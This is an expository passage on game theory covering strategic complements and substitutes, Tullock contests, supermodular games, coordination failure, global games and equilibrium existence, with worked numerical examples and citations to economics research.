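Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* illustrates the first row with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. A homeowner who hears a noise at night takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other will. In the second row, each country would like to push its opponent around but would rather back down than fight.

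Whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes determines which kind of extremist can manipulate a conflict. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each leader's cost is private, but an extremist in country A knows the cost of A's leader and can send a public message before the leaders act. A message that makes country B more hawkish helps the extremist only if it moves country A in the direction the extremist wants. Only a provocateur can use such a message under complements, because A also becomes more hawkish, and only a pacifist can use one under substitutes, because A backs down. Their example of the pacifist case is Bertrand Russell's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

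When actions are strategic complements, the provocateur raises the risk of conflict even by staying silent. A provocation occurs only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise have chosen peace but can be frightened into aggression. B therefore takes silence as evidence that A's leader is not one of these moderates, and becomes more hawkish than if there were no provocateur. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, even if A's leader is a hawk.

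It is hard to tell whether actions in a real conflict are strategic complements or substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had either no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly a deterrent one. If so, the two sides respond differently, as the burglar and the police do. In the later bargaining model of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2020), military conditions determine which case applies. Actions are complements if the losses from conflict are small and striking first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise.

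### Contests

In a contest, players spend effort or money to improve their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Lobbying for a licence, fighting a lawsuit and campaigning for office all have this form. In the standard model, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, effort works like buying lottery tickets. If the prize is worth V, total effort is X and the others' combined effort is X_-i, player i's payoff is

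u_i = V·x_i/X − x_i.

The marginal return is V·X_-i/X² − 1, and the cross-partial is

V(x_i − X_-i)/X³.

In a Tullock contest for a prize V, player i exerts effort x_i, the others exert X_-i in total, and player i's expected payoff is V·x_i/(x_i + X_-i) − x_i. More effort by the others raises player i's marginal payoff from effort if player i exerts more than all the others combined, and lowers it if player i exerts less. Setting the marginal payoff to zero gives the best reply, √(V·X_-i) − X_-i, as long as this is positive. With a prize of 100, the best reply rises until the others' effort reaches 25, then falls, and is zero from 100 onwards.

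| Others' effort | Best reply | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |

In a two-player contest, the favourite, who is more likely to win, can relax when the underdog makes little effort but has to work harder when the underdog threatens to catch up. When the favourite works harder, the contest becomes more lopsided and a modest effort by the underdog is less likely to matter. The efforts are therefore strategic complements for the favourite and strategic substitutes for the underdog.

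The opposite signs do not depend on Tullock's formula. One player's chance of winning is 1 minus the other's, so the cross-partials of the two chances are equal and opposite. Multiplying each by the value of the prize to that player does not change its sign, and the cost of a player's own effort does not affect the payoff cross-partials. The two players' payoff cross-partials therefore cannot both be strictly positive or both be strictly negative.

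The formula does affect which player treats efforts as complements and which treats them as substitutes. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, considers contests in which effort and luck determine each player's performance and the best performance wins. In a large family of such contests, the favourite treats efforts as complements if luck affects both players in the same way. This may not hold if luck affects them differently, for example if one of two product developers takes more unusual approaches and so gets more variable results.

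With three or more equal contestants, each exerts less effort than the others combined, so near the symmetric equilibrium, efforts are strategic substitutes for everyone.

### Stronger favourites and early moves

Because the signs are opposite, a contest organiser who wants both players to work harder should offer a bonus to the underdog rather than to the favourite. Suppose the favourite values the prize at 150 and the underdog at 100. In equilibrium the favourite exerts 36 units of effort and the underdog 24. If the underdog's value falls to 75, the underdog's effort falls to 16.7, and the favourite responds by reducing effort to 33.3. If instead the favourite's value rises to 300, the favourite's effort rises to 56.25 and the underdog's falls to 18.75. Kirkegaard shows that this pattern also holds in the larger family.

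The signs also determine how players use a chance to move first. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who can commit to an effort level in advance chooses more effort than in the simultaneous game, while an underdog chooses less. Each does so to reduce the rival's effort. With prize values of 150 and 100, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Both move together | Favourite moves first | Underdog moves first |
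|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite's effort | 36 | 56.25 | 33.3 |
| Underdog's effort | 24 | 18.75 | 16.7 |
| Favourite's payoff | 54 | 56.25 | 66.7 |
| Underdog's payoff | 16 | 6.25 | 16.7 |

In a contest between a favourite and an underdog, both do best when the underdog moves first, because the underdog then holds back and the favourite exerts less effort in response. Shogren and Baik (1992) ran such a contest as an experiment in *Favorites and Underdogs*. Favourites who moved first did exert more effort than in the simultaneous equilibrium, and underdogs often chose the best reply.

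### Contests as Cournot competition

Tullock's payoff is also the profit of a Cournot firm that sells x_i units at a price of V/X and has a unit cost of 1. At that price buyers always spend V in total, so demand has an elasticity of 1. The firms in effect compete for shares of a fixed amount of spending, as contestants compete for shares of the win probability. *Markets for Influence* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2009) credits this equivalence to Okuguchi and Szidarovszky.

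At this elasticity, a firm expands in response to a rival's expansion if its market share is above one half, the same threshold that separates a favourite from an underdog. The earlier example of two firms with unit costs of 1 and 3 and a price of 16/X is therefore a contest for a prize of 16, in which effort costs one player three times as much as the other.

Menezes and Quiggin argue that economists should ask what players choose in a contest, just as they ask what firms choose in an oligopoly. Suppose two equal candidates buy influence in a market where its price rises with the total amount they buy. If each chooses how much money to spend, as in Tullock's model, together they spend half the value of the prize. If each chooses how much influence to buy, they spend a third of it, and if they compete by offering a price, they spend all of it.

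### Two-action examples

Adopting a technology is a strategic complement if its value comes from compatibility. In Jackson and Zenou's version, a person gains b from adopting if a contact has also adopted and loses c if the contact has not, so the contact's adoption raises the gain from adopting by b + c. With many contacts, adopting is worthwhile if at least a share c/(b + c) of them adopt. If b = 3 and c = 2, somebody with ten contacts needs four of them to adopt. Adoption is instead a strategic substitute if one adopter can serve everybody nearby. For example, buying a ladder is less worthwhile if a neighbour already owns one and lends it freely.

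Withdrawals from a shaky bank can be complements because they leave less for those who stay. Milgrom and Roberts claim this only for "some specifications" of the standard model, and an example with three depositors shows how it can fail. Suppose each depositor gets 12 if all three stay, but any withdrawal forces a sale that raises only 12 in total. Those who withdraw get up to 10 each, sharing the money equally if it runs short, and those who stay share whatever remains. A depositor's gain from withdrawing is −2 if nobody else withdraws, 5 if one other does and 4 if both do. The gain falls from 5 to 4 because the second withdrawal by others reduces the payoff from staying by 1, from 1 to 0, but reduces the payoff from withdrawing by 2, from 6 to 4. Increasing differences therefore fails, but single crossing holds because the gain never turns from positive to negative as more of the others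 withdraw.

Vaccination is a strategic substitute if the vaccine reduces transmission. Suppose an illness lowers an unvaccinated person's payoff by 100, while the vaccine gives full protection but lowers the payoff by 10 through its price and discomfort. An unvaccinated person's risk of infection is 30 per cent if none of their contacts are vaccinated and 5 per cent if all of them are. The gain from vaccination then falls from 20 to −5 as the contacts get vaccinated. If the vaccine protected only the person who took it, other people's vaccinations would leave the risk at 30 per cent, and the cross-effect would be zero.

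## Equilibria under strategic complements

The two barbers had no pure equilibrium because each sometimes wanted to charge less when the other charged more. This cannot happen under strategic complements, so a pure equilibrium always exists if payoffs are continuous and each action has an upper and a lower limit. We can find one by starting everybody at the highest action and letting them repeatedly switch to their best replies.

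Suppose three traders search for partners. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 2 and receives

u_i = ½·x_i·Σ_{j≠i} x_j − x_i³/3.

Trader i's marginal return is ½·Σ_{j≠i} x_j − x_i², and every cross-partial is ½. The best reply is the square root of the other two traders' average effort, so it is √x if both choose x. A common effort x is an equilibrium if x = √x, which holds only at 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when all three traders start at the same effort and switch to their best replies each round.

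| Starting effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the process reaches an equilibrium

If every player starts at the highest action and switches each round to their largest best reply, no action can rise in the first round. In each later round, every player faces others who are doing no more than before, so their largest best reply is again no higher. The actions never rise and cannot go below the lowest one available, so they approach a limit.

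The limit is an equilibrium. In every round, each player's new action is a best reply to the others' previous actions. As play converges, the difference between new and previous actions goes to zero. Because payoffs are continuous, each player's action in the limit is therefore a best reply to the others' actions in the limit.

Starting everyone at the highest action and repeatedly using the largest best replies leads down to the largest equilibrium. The players start at or above every equilibrium, and they remain so in each round because best replies to higher actions are no lower. By the same argument, starting everyone at the lowest action and using the smallest best replies leads up to the smallest equilibrium.

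The traders who start at 0.25 are not at the bottom of the range, but their first move is upwards, so all their later moves are too. They stop at the next equilibrium above 0.25.

The argument also works when best replies jump, as in the example of the two offices and the messaging system. The process stays at the top if both offices start by moving everybody, and at the bottom if both start by moving nobody, so both outcomes are equilibria.

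### How the equilibria are arranged

In 1955, Alfred Tarski proved a fixed-point theorem that relies only on order. Suppose a rule maps each combination of actions to a combination of actions, and raising the input never lowers the output. Tarski showed that such a rule leaves at least one combination unchanged. The largest unchanged combination is the lowest one that is at least as high as every combination the rule raises or leaves unchanged. For common efforts in the search game, the rule √x raises or leaves unchanged every effort from 0 to 1, so the largest equilibrium is 1.

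The equilibria of a supermodular game also form a complete lattice, a result that Vives and Vravosinos credit to Vives and to Lin Zhou. This means that for any set of equilibria, there is a lowest equilibrium at or above all of them and a highest equilibrium at or below all of them.

Suppose Ann and Bob will each join a chat app only if the other does, and the same is true of Cat and Dan. Eve will join only if all four of the others do. There are four equilibria: nobody joins, only Ann and Bob join, only Cat and Dan join, or all five join. Neither pair's equilibrium is higher than the other's. If we combine them, so that both pairs join but Eve does not, the result is not an equilibrium, because Eve then wants to join too. There is still a lowest equilibrium above both, in which all five join.

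The search game has a simpler structure because the traders are identical and every cross-partial is strictly positive. If one trader searched more than another, the first would face a lower total effort from the other two traders than the second does, and so would want to search less than the second, a contradiction. All equilibria are therefore symmetric. Vives and Vravosinos note that this holds for any symmetric game with strictly positive cross-partials in which each player chooses one number.

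### What rational players can rule out

An action is strictly dominated if another action earns more whatever the other players do. In the search game, any effort above 1.41 is strictly dominated by 1.41, because the marginal return is negative above that level even if both other traders choose 2. Once the traders know that nobody will exceed 1.41, efforts above 1.19 are also dominated. Each round of elimination removes the same actions as a round of best replies starting from the highest efforts.

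In general, let m be a player's largest best reply when everyone else chooses their highest action, and let y be any action above m. Moving from m to y lowers the player's payoff against those highest actions. By increasing differences, it lowers the payoff at least as much against any lower actions. So m strictly dominates y, and we can repeat the argument with the actions that remain.

Milgrom and Roberts use this argument in their central theorem. In a supermodular game, every action that survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions lies between the player's actions in the smallest and largest equilibria. The same bounds apply to mixed equilibria and to correlated equilibria, in which players act on signals that may be related. They also apply to rationalizable actions, which a player can justify by beliefs about others who also choose rationally.

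If there is only one pure equilibrium, the two bounds coincide and the game is dominance-solvable. For example, suppose the two shoe shops can charge anything from 0 to 6, and each shop's best reply to the other's price x is 3 + x/4. Only prices between 3 and 4.5 remain after one round of deletion, between 3.75 and 4.13 after two, and between 3.94 and 4.03 after three. If each shop knows that the other is rational, that the other knows the same about it, and so on, it can work out that both will charge 4.

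The search game is less predictable. Deletion from above leaves the efforts from 0 to 1, and deletion from below removes nothing. Every effort y in that range survives because it is the best reply when both other traders choose y², which is also in the range. A trader could therefore justify an effort of 0.5 even though no equilibrium includes it.

A game with strategic complements has only one equilibrium if each player's best reply rises by less than one unit when all the others raise their actions by one unit. If such a game had more than one equilibrium, some player's action would differ most between the largest and the smallest. Everyone else's action would differ by no more than that player's, so the player's best reply would differ by less than the player's action. This is a contradiction, because each player's action in equilibrium is a best reply. Milgrom and Roberts apply a condition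 of this kind to log profits to show that price competition with logit or constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand has a unique equilibrium and is dominance-solvable.

### Several equilibria and coordination failure

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, show that strategic complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for a symmetric game to have more than one symmetric equilibrium. At some point, a player's best reply must also rise by at least one unit when all the others raise their actions by one unit. In the search game, the best reply's slope is above 1 when the others' effort is below 0.25, but only ½ at the active equilibrium.

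The traders' idle equilibrium is fragile, because if they all made any positive effort, their effort would start to climb towards 1. But a bad equilibrium can also be stable, so that play returns to it after a small disturbance. Cooper and John illustrate this with a simplified version of Peter Diamond's 1982 model of an economy in which people must find trading partners.

Suppose each person can make one good at a random cost between 0 and 1. Producers cannot consume their own good, but can swap it for another worth 1 if the one person they meet has also produced. Each person chooses a cutoff in advance, which is the highest cost at which they will produce. Suppose the share of people with a cost below e is 3e² − 2e³, so most costs are near the middle. If everyone else uses the cutoff e, this share is also the chance of meeting someone with a good to swap. Producing is worthwhile if the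 cost is below that chance, so the best reply is a cutoff of 3e² − 2e³.

| Equilibrium cutoff | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who produce | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Expected payoff | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Slope of the best reply | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

If everyone starts with a cutoff of 0.6, successive best replies move the cutoff to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and eventually 1. From 0.4, they move it to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and eventually 0. The equilibrium at 0.5 is unstable because the slope of the best-reply function there is above 1, so best replies magnify any small departure from it.

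Cooper and John use the term "coordination failure" for an economy stuck in one equilibrium when everyone would prefer another. Everyone in this economy would be better off if everyone produced, but a person who produced alone would bear the cost of production and find nobody to trade with. This can explain underemployment without rigid wages or mistaken expectations.

Some games have a range of equilibria. In the joint project whose output is the smaller of two efforts, each person's best reply is to match the other's effort. Every pair of equal efforts is therefore an equilibrium, and each person earns half a unit more for each extra unit of effort that both put in.

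A mixed equilibrium usually exists between two pure ones, but there are reasons not to expect people to play it. In the bank example, withdrawing instead of staying changes a depositor's payoff by −2 if the other stays and by 3 if the other withdraws. A depositor is therefore indifferent when the other withdraws with 40 per cent probability. If each comes to think the other is slightly more likely than that to withdraw, both strictly prefer to withdraw. Echenique and Edlin show that properly mixed equilibria are unstable under strict complementarity when players best-respond to their current beliefs and expect higher actions after seeing higher actions.

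### Which equilibrium the players prefer

Which equilibrium the players prefer depends on the spillovers, as in the search game with two traders. Suppose every spillover is positive, and let y and z be two equilibria, with y the higher one. Because y is an equilibrium, player i does at least as well with y_i as with z_i when the others choose y_-i. Because spillovers are positive, player i does at least as well with z_i when the others choose y_-i as when they choose z_-i. Player i is therefore at least as well off in y as in z.

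In the search game, each trader earns 2/3 in the active equilibrium and 0 in the idle one. If spillovers are negative, players are better off in lower equilibria. The two depositors, for example, are better off when both stay. If spillovers are positive for some players and negative for others, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a new technology that replaces an old one. People the old technology served badly prefer the equilibrium in which the most people switch, while people it served well prefer the one in which the fewest do.

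Even the best equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. If all three traders chose an effort of 2, each would earn 4/3, twice as much as in the active equilibrium. But a trader whose partners both chose 2 could earn 1.89 by reducing their own effort to 1.41.

### The multiplier

Suppose a new meeting place makes searching 10 per cent more productive, so that the coefficient ½ in the traders' payoff becomes 0.55. The best reply to a common effort x is now √(1.1x). A trader who expected the others to stay at 1 would raise effort to about 1.05. But the others raise their efforts too, so all three end up at 1.1, an increase about twice as large.

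For a small change, the ratio is exactly 2. Let d be the amount by which each player would respond if the others did nothing, and let s be the slope of the best reply when all the others move together. If everyone's action rises by Δ in the new equilibrium, then

Δ = d + s·Δ, and therefore Δ = d/(1 − s).

The slope at the active equilibrium is ½, so the multiplier 1/(1 − s) is 2. With a slope of 0.9, the multiplier would be 10. The idle equilibrium does not move, because better search does not help if nobody else is searching.

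Cooper and John also consider a change that affects only one player. Suppose trader 1 alone has a reason to search harder, and would raise effort by 0.010 if the others did not respond. In the new equilibrium, trader 1's effort rises by about 0.012 and the other two traders' by about 0.004 each. The total increase is 0.020, so the multiplier is again 2.

In one of Cooper and John's models, each of two sectors spends half its income on the other's product. Extra spending from outside raises one sector's output, which raises its spending on the other sector, and so on. The slope is again ½, so output rises by twice the direct effect, as in a textbook Keynesian model.

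### Equilibria that move the wrong way

Many changes, such as a subsidy to production, raise every player's marginal return. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the largest and smallest equilibria of a supermodular game then rise or stay the same. The change raises every best reply, so if players start from their highest or lowest strategies and repeatedly choose best replies, their strategies stay at or above where they would have been without the change. Economists can therefore predict the direction in which these equilibria move without solving the game or knowing how many equilibria it has.

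The prediction does not cover equilibria between the smallest and the largest. In the production example, suppose the government pays 0.06 to everyone who produces. The best reply becomes 3e² − 2e³ + 0.06, capped at 1. The equilibrium cutoffs move from 0, 0.5 and 1 to about 0.08, 0.37 and 1, so the middle one falls even though the subsidy makes production more attractive.

This follows from the multiplier formula, 1/(1 − s). At the middle equilibrium the slope s is 1.5, so the multiplier is −2, and a small subsidy lowers the equilibrium cutoff by twice the subsidy. But players who start at 0.5 would not move to the new equilibrium at 0.37. The subsidy raises their best reply to 0.56, and further best replies raise the cutoff to 1.

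Echenique proved a general version in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* (2000, published in 2002). Suppose we follow one equilibrium continuously as a change raises every player's marginal return. If the equilibrium does not rise throughout, it must be unstable somewhere along the way. This extends Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, which links an equilibrium's stability to the direction it moves, to games with many players and several equilibria. An economist who expects to observe only stable equilibria can therefore ignore those that fall after such a change.

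Kwong (2014), in *A correspondence principle for cooperative differential equations*, studies models in which behaviour adjusts continuously. In these models, too, stable equilibria must move in the expected direction, and under broader conditions an equilibrium that moves in the expected direction must be stable.

A temporary change can also have a permanent effect. In the production example, a subsidy above about 0.096 eliminates the low and middle equilibria, so best replies lead from no production to full production. Once everyone is producing, the government can withdraw the subsidy, because full production is a stable equilibrium without it.

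### Private information and mistaken inference

Players often have private information, such as their own costs. If the actions are strategic complements whatever that information is, they remain so when players average over what they don't know, because adding payoffs preserves increasing differences. The game still has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, each specifying what every player does for each piece of information that player might have.

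Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, show that similar bounds hold for "cursed" players, who correctly predict how often others will take each action but ignore what those actions reveal about the others' information. Bidders in an auction make this mistake if they forget that winning suggests everyone else thought the object was worth less.

Suppose a market has a 75 per cent chance of being good. Firm 1 knows whether it is good and enters only if it is. Firm 2 does not know. If firm 2 enters, it earns 1 if firm 1 enters too. If firm 1 stays out, firm 2 loses 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one. A rational firm 2 realises that firm 1 stays out only when the market is bad, so it expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −0.5 from entering, and stays out. A cursed firm 2 also expects firm 1 to stay out a quarter of the time, but thinks the market still has a 75 per cent chance of being good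 when that happens. It therefore expects to lose 2 on average when firm 1 stays out, so it expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0.25 from entering, and enters.

Cohen and Li prove that under strategic complements, the actions that survive repeated deletion by cursed players lie between a largest and a smallest cursed equilibrium. This holds because a cursed player behaves like a rational player whose payoffs have been averaged over what the player does not know, and this averaging preserves complementarity. If there is only one cursed equilibrium, repeated deletion leads to it. Rational and cursed reasoning therefore each give a definite prediction in the entry game, but the predictions are opposite, so predicting play in a dominance-solvable game requires knowing how its players draw inferences.

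### How private information can select an equilibrium

Private information can also reduce several equilibria to one. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced games of this kind, called global games, in 1993. Vives uses a model of technology adoption to explain how they work.

Each of many people decides whether to adopt a technology. Adopting is worth β times the share of people who adopt, minus a private cost. Costs are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two people's costs have correlation r, where 0 ≤ r < 1. In the largest and smallest equilibria, people adopt if their cost is below some threshold t.

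Consider a person whose cost is exactly t. Because costs are correlated, this person expects anyone else's cost to be about r·t + (1 − r)·μ, with a standard deviation of σ·√(1 − r²). The share of others with a cost below t is therefore expected to be Φ(√((1 − r)/(1 + r))·(t − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the threshold, the expected benefit must equal the cost:

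β·Φ(√((1 − r)/(1 + r))·(t − μ)/σ) = t.

The slope of the left-hand side is at most β·√((1 − r)/(1 + r))/(σ·√(2π)). If this bound is less than 1, which is Vives's uniqueness condition, the equation has only one solution, so there is only one equilibrium.

For example, let β = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. If costs are independent, the maximum slope is about 2, and there are three equilibrium thresholds, at about 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. If the correlation is 0.8, the maximum slope is 0.66, and the only threshold is 0.5.

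We can also reach this threshold by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. People with a negative cost adopt regardless of what others do. Knowing this, people with costs up to 0.08 adopt too, then people with costs up to 0.14, then up to 0.19, and so on towards 0.5. Similarly, people with costs above 1 never adopt, which discourages those with costs above 0.92, then 0.86, then 0.81, and so on down towards 0.5.

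A unique equilibrium is more likely if adopters benefit less from each other, if costs vary more, or if costs are more closely correlated. But if the correlation is exactly 1, everyone has the same cost and knows it, so any cost between 0 and 1 allows both an equilibrium in which everybody adopts and one in which nobody does. A correlation just below 1 eliminates one of them. A person at the threshold then expects about half of the others to have lower costs, whatever the threshold is. The best reply therefore hardly depends on the threshold others use, and the only equilibrium threshold is close to β/2.

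Public news has a multiplier effect in this model. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and everyone learns that the mean cost is 0.6 instead of 0.5. If people kept their threshold at 0.5, the expected share of adopters would fall from 50 to 31 per cent. But everyone knows the others have received the same bad news, so the threshold falls to 0.32 and the expected share falls to 8 per cent.

Players with private information may end up in an equilibrium other than the one they prefer. Carlsson and van Damme found that in games with two players and two actions, very small errors in the players' information select the risk-dominant equilibrium, as long as each action is sometimes best whatever the other player does. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium in which both players take the action that is better against an opponent equally likely to choose either one. A depositor who thinks the other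 is equally likely to stay or withdraw expects to gain ½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = 0.5 by withdrawing. The selected equilibrium is therefore the bank run, although both depositors would be better off if both stayed.

With more than two actions, small errors may not select the same equilibrium in every case. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, a 2025 working paper by Veiel, shows that selection in a class of two-player games can fail only if there is a cycle of profitable moves, in which the players take turns moving and eventually return to where they began. It also proves that any such cycle in a two-player supermodular game must have at least six moves, and gives a six-move example in which each player has three actions.

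It also proves that there are no cycles if each player's payoff is the product of a number that depends only on the player's own action and a number that depends only on the opponent's. For instance, a firm's payoff might be the size of its investment multiplied by a market return that depends on the other firm's investment. Combined with Veiel's theorem, this implies that small errors select a single equilibrium no matter how many actions there are. But such payoffs are quite restrictive. The firm would invest as much as possible if the return is positive and as little as possible if it is negative, so an intermediate investment is never its only best reply.

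## Equilibria under strategic substitutes and in mixed games

Under strategic complements, a pure equilibrium exists, and if there are several, one is the largest and another the smallest. Neither statement is true in general under strategic substitutes.

*On the (non-)lattice structure of the equilibrium set* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2007) explains where Tarski's argument fails. Tarski takes all the combinations of actions that best replies raise or leave unchanged, and finds the largest equilibrium as the lowest combination at least as high as all of them. For the two mines, best replies raise outputs of (6, 0) to (6, 3) and outputs of (0, 6) to (3, 6). The lowest combination at least as high as both (6, 0) and (0, 6) is (6, 6). But the best replies to (6, 6) are (3, 3), so it is not an equilibrium.

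Applying best replies twice gives a nondecreasing function, because the second round reverses the direction of the first. For the two mines, two rounds turn an output of x into 3 + x/4. Only an output of 4 stays the same, so 4 is the equilibrium. With three mines that all produce the same amount, two rounds leave any output from 0 to 6 unchanged, although the only equilibrium is 3 each.

### No equilibrium lies above another

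Suppose that each player always has a single best reply, which never rises when the others' actions rise. Let x and y be two equilibria, with every action in y at least as high as in x. For each player, the others' actions are at least as high in y as in x, so the player's best reply is no higher in y. Since equilibrium actions are best replies, no action is higher in y than in x, and the two equilibria are the same.

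If there are several equilibria, some players therefore do more in one and others do more in another. In the network of four farmers, the central farmer tests 3 plots in one equilibrium, and the three outer farmers test 3 each in the other. The central farmer prefers the second equilibrium, and the outer farmers prefer the first.

The proof requires each player to have a unique best reply. If every player's payoff is constant, the game belongs to both classes and every combination of actions is an equilibrium. Roy and Sabarwal's version allows ties as long as no best reply to higher actions is at least as high as a best reply to lower ones.

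A game of strategic substitutes in which each player chooses one number has at most one symmetric equilibrium. If there were two, every player would choose a higher number in one than in the other, but under strategic substitutes a player's best response does not rise when the others choose higher numbers.

### A game with no pure equilibrium

Ann, Bob and Cat each value the use of a ladder at 3, and a ladder costs 2. Ann would lend a ladder to Bob, Bob to Cat, and Cat to Ann, but nobody lends to anyone else or passes on a borrowed ladder. A person gains 1 by buying a ladder if their lender hasn't bought one and loses 2 if their lender has, so the purchases are strategic substitutes.

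Bob can borrow a ladder only from Ann, Cat only from Bob, and Ann only from Cat. If Ann buys a ladder, Bob borrows it and does not buy. Cat then has nobody to borrow from and buys one, so Ann would have done better to borrow Cat's. If Ann does not buy, Bob does, and Cat borrows from him. Ann is left without a ladder and would have done better to buy one. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each player buys with probability 1/3.

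A fourth neighbour would solve the problem. If Cat lent to Dan and Dan lent to Ann, then Ann and Cat could buy while Bob and Dan borrowed, or the other way round. The original three could also settle if they all lent to one another, because one person would buy and the other two would borrow.

### Which networks guarantee an equilibrium

Reversing the order of one player's actions turns a two-player game of substitutes into one of complements. Neary shows exactly when a similar relabelling works on a network where each player has two actions.

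The effect of player j on player i's incentives is i's gain from choosing the high action over the low one when j's action is high, minus that gain when j's action is low. Swapping the names of i's two actions changes the sign of each gain, and swapping the names of j's actions exchanges the two cases. Either swap alone reverses the sign of the effect, and doing both leaves it unchanged.

To turn substitutes into complements, we therefore have to relabel exactly one of the two players at every link. If the network is bipartite, we can relabel everyone in one of its two groups. Conversely, if a relabelling works, every link joins a relabelled player to one who kept the original labels, so the network is bipartite.

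The argument also works for longer ordered lists of actions. The four farmers' network is bipartite, with the central farmer in one group and the outer farmers in the other. Suppose each farmer has 3 plots, and we count the plots the central farmer leaves untested and the plots each outer farmer tests. All four numbers are 0 in one equilibrium and 3 in the other. Neither equilibrium was above the other in the original description, but now they are the smallest and the largest.

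Neary also proves that bipartite networks are the only ones on which every two-action game of strategic substitutes has a pure equilibrium. If the network is bipartite, swapping the labels of the two actions for one group of players turns the game into one of strategic complements, which has a pure equilibrium. Restoring the original labels then gives a pure equilibrium of the original game.

If the network is not bipartite, it contains a cycle with an odd number of players, and we can construct a game like the ladder game on it. We choose payoffs so that each player on the cycle wants to differ from the player before, whatever their other neighbours do. For a player with three neighbours, for example, the low action can have a payoff of 0 and the high action a payoff of 2.5, minus 3 if the player before chooses high, and minus 1 for each of the other two neighbours who chooses high. The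 payoff from the high action is then at least 0.5 if the player before chooses low and at most −0.5 otherwise. We give players outside the cycle payoffs that make the low action best whatever the others do. A pure equilibrium would have to alternate between high and low around the cycle, which is impossible with an odd number of players.

Networks that link buyers to sellers, or workers to firms, are bipartite. But if every firm in a market affects every other, any three firms form an odd cycle. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium in Cournot competition among three or more firms, although one usually exists for other reasons.

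### What restores existence

A pure equilibrium exists, whatever the signs of the cross-partials, if payoffs are continuous and are concave in each player's own action, and each action can take any value between two limits. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat share firewood in the same one-way circle, and each wants access to 3 sacks in total. Each person's best reply is 3 minus the lender's stock, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to buy 1.5 sacks. The ladder game has no such equilibrium because each player can buy only a whole ladder or none.

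Concavity often fails in industries where firms have start-up costs or where larger plants are more efficient. Novshek (1985), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, proves that an equilibrium still exists if each firm's marginal revenue falls as the other firms' total output rises. The firms can have different technologies, and their marginal costs need not rise with output. In the notation used earlier for Cournot competition, the condition is

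P′(X) + x_i·P″(X) ≤ 0.

This is the cross-partial, so the condition makes outputs strategic substitutes, as Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2010) explain. The proof also relies on the game being aggregative, meaning a firm's payoff depends only on its own output and the total output of all firms.

For example, suppose three mines face the usual price of 12 minus total output, but each must pay 12 to open. If the other mines dig T units in total, an open mine digs 6 − T/2 and earns (6 − T/2)² before the opening cost. It therefore opens only if T is at most about 5.07, and its best reply drops from about 3.46 to 0 at that threshold.

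There is no symmetric pure equilibrium. If all three mines opened, each would dig 3 units and earn 9, less than the cost of opening. There are three equilibria in which two mines dig 4 units each, and three in which a single mine digs 6. As the earlier proof suggests, none of the six lies above another.

We can see why an equilibrium must exist here by constructing a single function that all three mines in effect maximise:

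Φ = Σ(12x_i − x_i²) − Σ_{i<j} x_i·x_j − 12 × (number of open mines).

If one mine alone changes its output, Φ changes by exactly as much as that mine's profit. So when Φ is at its maximum, no mine can gain by changing its output alone. The maximum here is 24, and all six equilibria reach it.

Most games have no function that tracks payoffs so exactly. But *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* (2006) shows that games of strategic substitutes with suitable aggregation have a weaker version, a "pseudo-potential". An action that maximises it, holding the others' actions fixed, is a best reply. Pure equilibria therefore exist even if firms can produce only whole units. Jensen's *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials* extends the approach to other summaries of players' actions, such as a combination of their mean and variance.

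In *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, Kukushkin (2015) uses the same technique to prove that players in such games never cycle when they switch to best replies one at a time. With finitely many actions, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. These theorems don't apply to the ladder game because each person cares about a different neighbour's purchase rather than a common total.

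Without decreasing best replies, an aggregative structure does not guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose two firms sell ore to buyers who always spend 16, so the price is 16/X when total output is X. Firm 1 can build a plant that produces 3 or 6 units, and firm 2 can build one that produces 1 or 2. For each firm, the larger plant costs 2 more.

| Extra revenue from the larger plant | Rival has the smaller plant | Rival has the larger plant |
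|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1.71 | 2.40 |
| Firm 2 | 2.40 | 1.71 |

Firm 1, which has most of the market, wants the larger plant only if firm 2 has one too. Firm 2 wants the larger plant only if firm 1 does not have one. Whatever plants the two firms choose, at least one of them would therefore want to switch. Novshek proves more generally that if the marginal-revenue condition fails at an output that some firm might choose, there is a set of firms for which no Cournot equilibrium exists.

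### When there is only one equilibrium

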